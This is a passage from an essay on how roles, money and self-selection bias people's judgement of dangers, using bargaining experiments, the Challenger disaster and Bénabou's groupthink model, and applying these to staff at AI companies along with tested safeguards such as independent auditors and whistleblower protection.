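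*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes a bargaining experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the case file and others only afterwards. Those who learned their role first settled less often, which suggests that the role changed how they read the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but the effect was substantially smaller. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) reviews this research and concludes that people evaluate information selectively. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein 1992) reports that in simulated negotiations, strikes lasted longer when the two sides were more biased about what was fair.

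These students were guessing at a sum of money, and no lives depended on their guesses. But they had held their roles for less than an hour. An engineer who has spent ten years on a product, and whose friends work on it too, has much stronger reasons to interpret the evidence in the product's favour.

### Getting used to warning signs

People can also come to accept a danger gradually. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. All seven people aboard were killed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals.

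In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers who kept approving space shuttle flights despite damage to the booster seals had mostly followed the rules. When they first found damage, they studied it, worked out that the seals still had some safety margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

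The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion of temperature had covered only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without seal damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

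Vaughan's account fits the years before the accident better than it fits the night before it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a fatal disaster. He had not become used to the damage, and the managers who overruled him knew that he objected.

### When denial is contagious

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou gives a different explanation for why whole groups ignore bad news. In his model, people care about how hopeful they feel now as well as what eventually happens to them. Suppose a bank's employees see signs that its investments are worthless. If their colleagues face the facts and stop buying, the damage will be limited, and the truth is bearable. If their colleagues keep buying, the bank may collapse, and everyone would lose their jobs and pensions. The truth is then more frightening,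 so each employee has more reason not to face it.

In the model, each person decides whether to work on a joint project. Work is worth θ_H if the project is sound and θ_L if it is not, and *q* is the chance that it is sound. A person's payoff depends partly on his own work, with weight α, and partly on his colleagues' work, with weight 1 − α. Denial is contagious if θ_L is negative, which means that carrying on with a bad project does damage. The same group can then settle into either realism or denial if

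(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L),

provided that people care about feeling hopeful to a moderate degree. The left side is the ordinary attraction of believing that the project is sound. The right side is the loss that other people's denial would cause, which a person can avoid thinking about by joining in.

In Bénabou's model, suppose a project has an 80% chance of being sound, and work on it is worth 10 if it is sound and −5 if it is not. Either realism or shared denial can then sustain itself if 5 times the weight of colleagues' work in each person's payoff is more than 0.2 × 15, or 3, which requires a weight above 60%. If work on an unsound project is worth −20, the threshold falls to 30%. A worse disaster can therefore make it easier for a group to share a delusion, though Bénabou notes that very bad news sometimes shocks people out of one. He also finds that subordinates tend to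 follow their leaders into realism or denial.

Bénabou cites research showing that before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than real estate lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the top of the market. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its shares until it collapsed. People who lost their own money this way probably believed what they told customers. That does not prove that they caught the belief from one another, and Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had formally tested the idea on a whole firm. His model also fits banks better than cigarette companies, because most of the harm from cigarettes fell on customers, not staff.

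### Doubters leave or never join

A company's staff can become more confident that its product is safe even if none of them changes their mind. Imagine a firm with 100 employees, half of whom believe the product is safe and half of whom doubt it. Each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of the believers leave. The firm fills the vacancies from applicants, 80% of whom are believers, because most doubters don't apply. After five years, about 83 employees will be believers. A manager who asks around will then hear much more agreement than before, though nobody has learned anything new about the product's safety.

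Some evidence suggests that people avoid work they disapprove of. In a survey that the economist Robert Frank published in 1996, nearly nine in ten Cornell students said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. On average they wanted over $20,000 a year more to work for Camel. Those willing to take the job for less may also differ in other ways. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) found that some people suspend their moral standards more readily than others, and that supervisors and co-workers reported more unethical behaviour from these people.

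It is hard to tell whether working at a firm persuades people of its argument or whether the firm attracts people who already believe it. Lawyers expect their own side to do better than it does, but Spamann (2024) reports the objection that lawyers also choose which side to work for, so the job may not have produced the belief. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning roles at random. A real company probably both attracts people who already believe the argument and persuades others after they join.

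### Does sincerity excuse them?

In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself into sincerely believing it is safe, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the emigrants' deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

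Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it. On the usual account, which Holly Smith set out in 1983, a person who is to blame for having a false belief is also to blame for acting on it. A doctor may be to blame for giving a harmful treatment, for example, if he gave it because he neglected to read about it. Gideon Rosen has objected that this depends on whether the doctor knew he was doing wrong when he neglected his reading. If he honestly saw nothing wrong with it, Rosen argues, he is to blame for neither his ignorance nor the harm. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

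Rosen's view would excuse people who did not ask because they cared too little. It is more reasonable to judge people by what they could have been expected to find out, given the warnings they had, how bad the harm might be and how easily they could have checked. By that standard, a shopkeeper in 1950 was not to blame for thinking cigarettes were harmless, but the head of a cigarette company with its own laboratory would soon have been.

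It also matters how someone stayed ignorant. A manager who reads a worrying study and gives it too little weight may only have made a mistake, but one who stops the study before it finishes must suspect what it would show. American law treats some such avoidance as equivalent to knowledge. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that "willful blindness" requires a defendant both to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Brown & Williamson lawyer who wanted BAT to "cease producing information" was recommending something close to this.

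BAT's managers in 1996 had decades of published evidence on smoking, so sincerely believing it was mere opinion was a poor excuse. Gioia was much less to blame for his first vote, because he had few reports and did not know about the crash tests. People elsewhere at Ford did know, and they should have told the recall office. Gioia had less excuse for his second vote. For years he taught the case to his students and maintained that he had been right, but he eventually decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

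Pressure that biases people's judgement doesn't excuse them, at least once they know about it. An executive who knows he could gain or lose a fortune depending on the answer has a good reason to let somebody else check it.

### What AI employees believe

Outsiders know much less about the motives of AI developers' staff than about the motives of cigarette executives. Nobody has published an archive of AI staff's private memos or a set of confidential interviews with them like BAT's.

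People at frontier AI firms have money at stake. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares and expects a long pause to halve their price. She would expect to lose $1.5 million, and the bargaining experiments suggest that this would affect how she reads the evidence on whether a pause would do any good. It doesn't show that she is wrong, and some employees have acted against their financial interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the press reported it, and he kept the shares.

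Self-selection probably matters more at AI companies than at most others. People who think AI is overrated have little reason to join a company that hopes to build superintelligence, and people who think nobody should build it mostly stay away. Those who join are likely to believe both that AI will be extremely powerful and that their employer should be the one to make it, and they could be right. This is an inference from who would want the job, and nobody has measured it.

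Resignations show that some employees have doubts, but they also remove those employees from the firm. OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic and later Jan Leike. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The departing employees may have done more good by warning the public than they could have by staying. But once a company's most worried employees leave, those who remain will find it easier to agree with each other.

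More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter is the best evidence that greed or denial alone doesn't explain what people inside these firms believe. Bénabou's model suggests that AI staff would play down the danger because a catastrophe would kill them too, but these employees publicly did the opposite. What they asked for could also make their shares less valuable.

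However, employees could sign the letter without stopping work, and many of their colleagues did not sign. The letter is therefore evidence that many employees take the danger seriously, but not that they have examined the claim that their own company should carry on in the meantime. If AI companies share a blind spot, it is more likely to concern that claim than the danger itself.

### Safeguards that people have tested

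Warning people about bias does not seem to help. When Babcock and colleagues told students about the self-serving bias, the students expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Only one of the 23 pairs who made these lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who did not make them. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. The experiment was small, but similar exercises have reduced overconfidence and several other biases. An AI company could require the team that wants to release a model to first write down the best case against releasing it.

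Even one open dissenter can make people less likely to go along with a group's mistake. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard everyone else misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person in the room answered correctly, they gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often.

But dissenters can be punished. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Most of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Bénabou's model suggests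 that companies should protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may prefer to silence them. That is a reason to protect them by law, as California's SB 53 does for some AI employees, rather than by a company policy that managers can change.

The best test of outside review comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors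 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The AI companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. They could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors.
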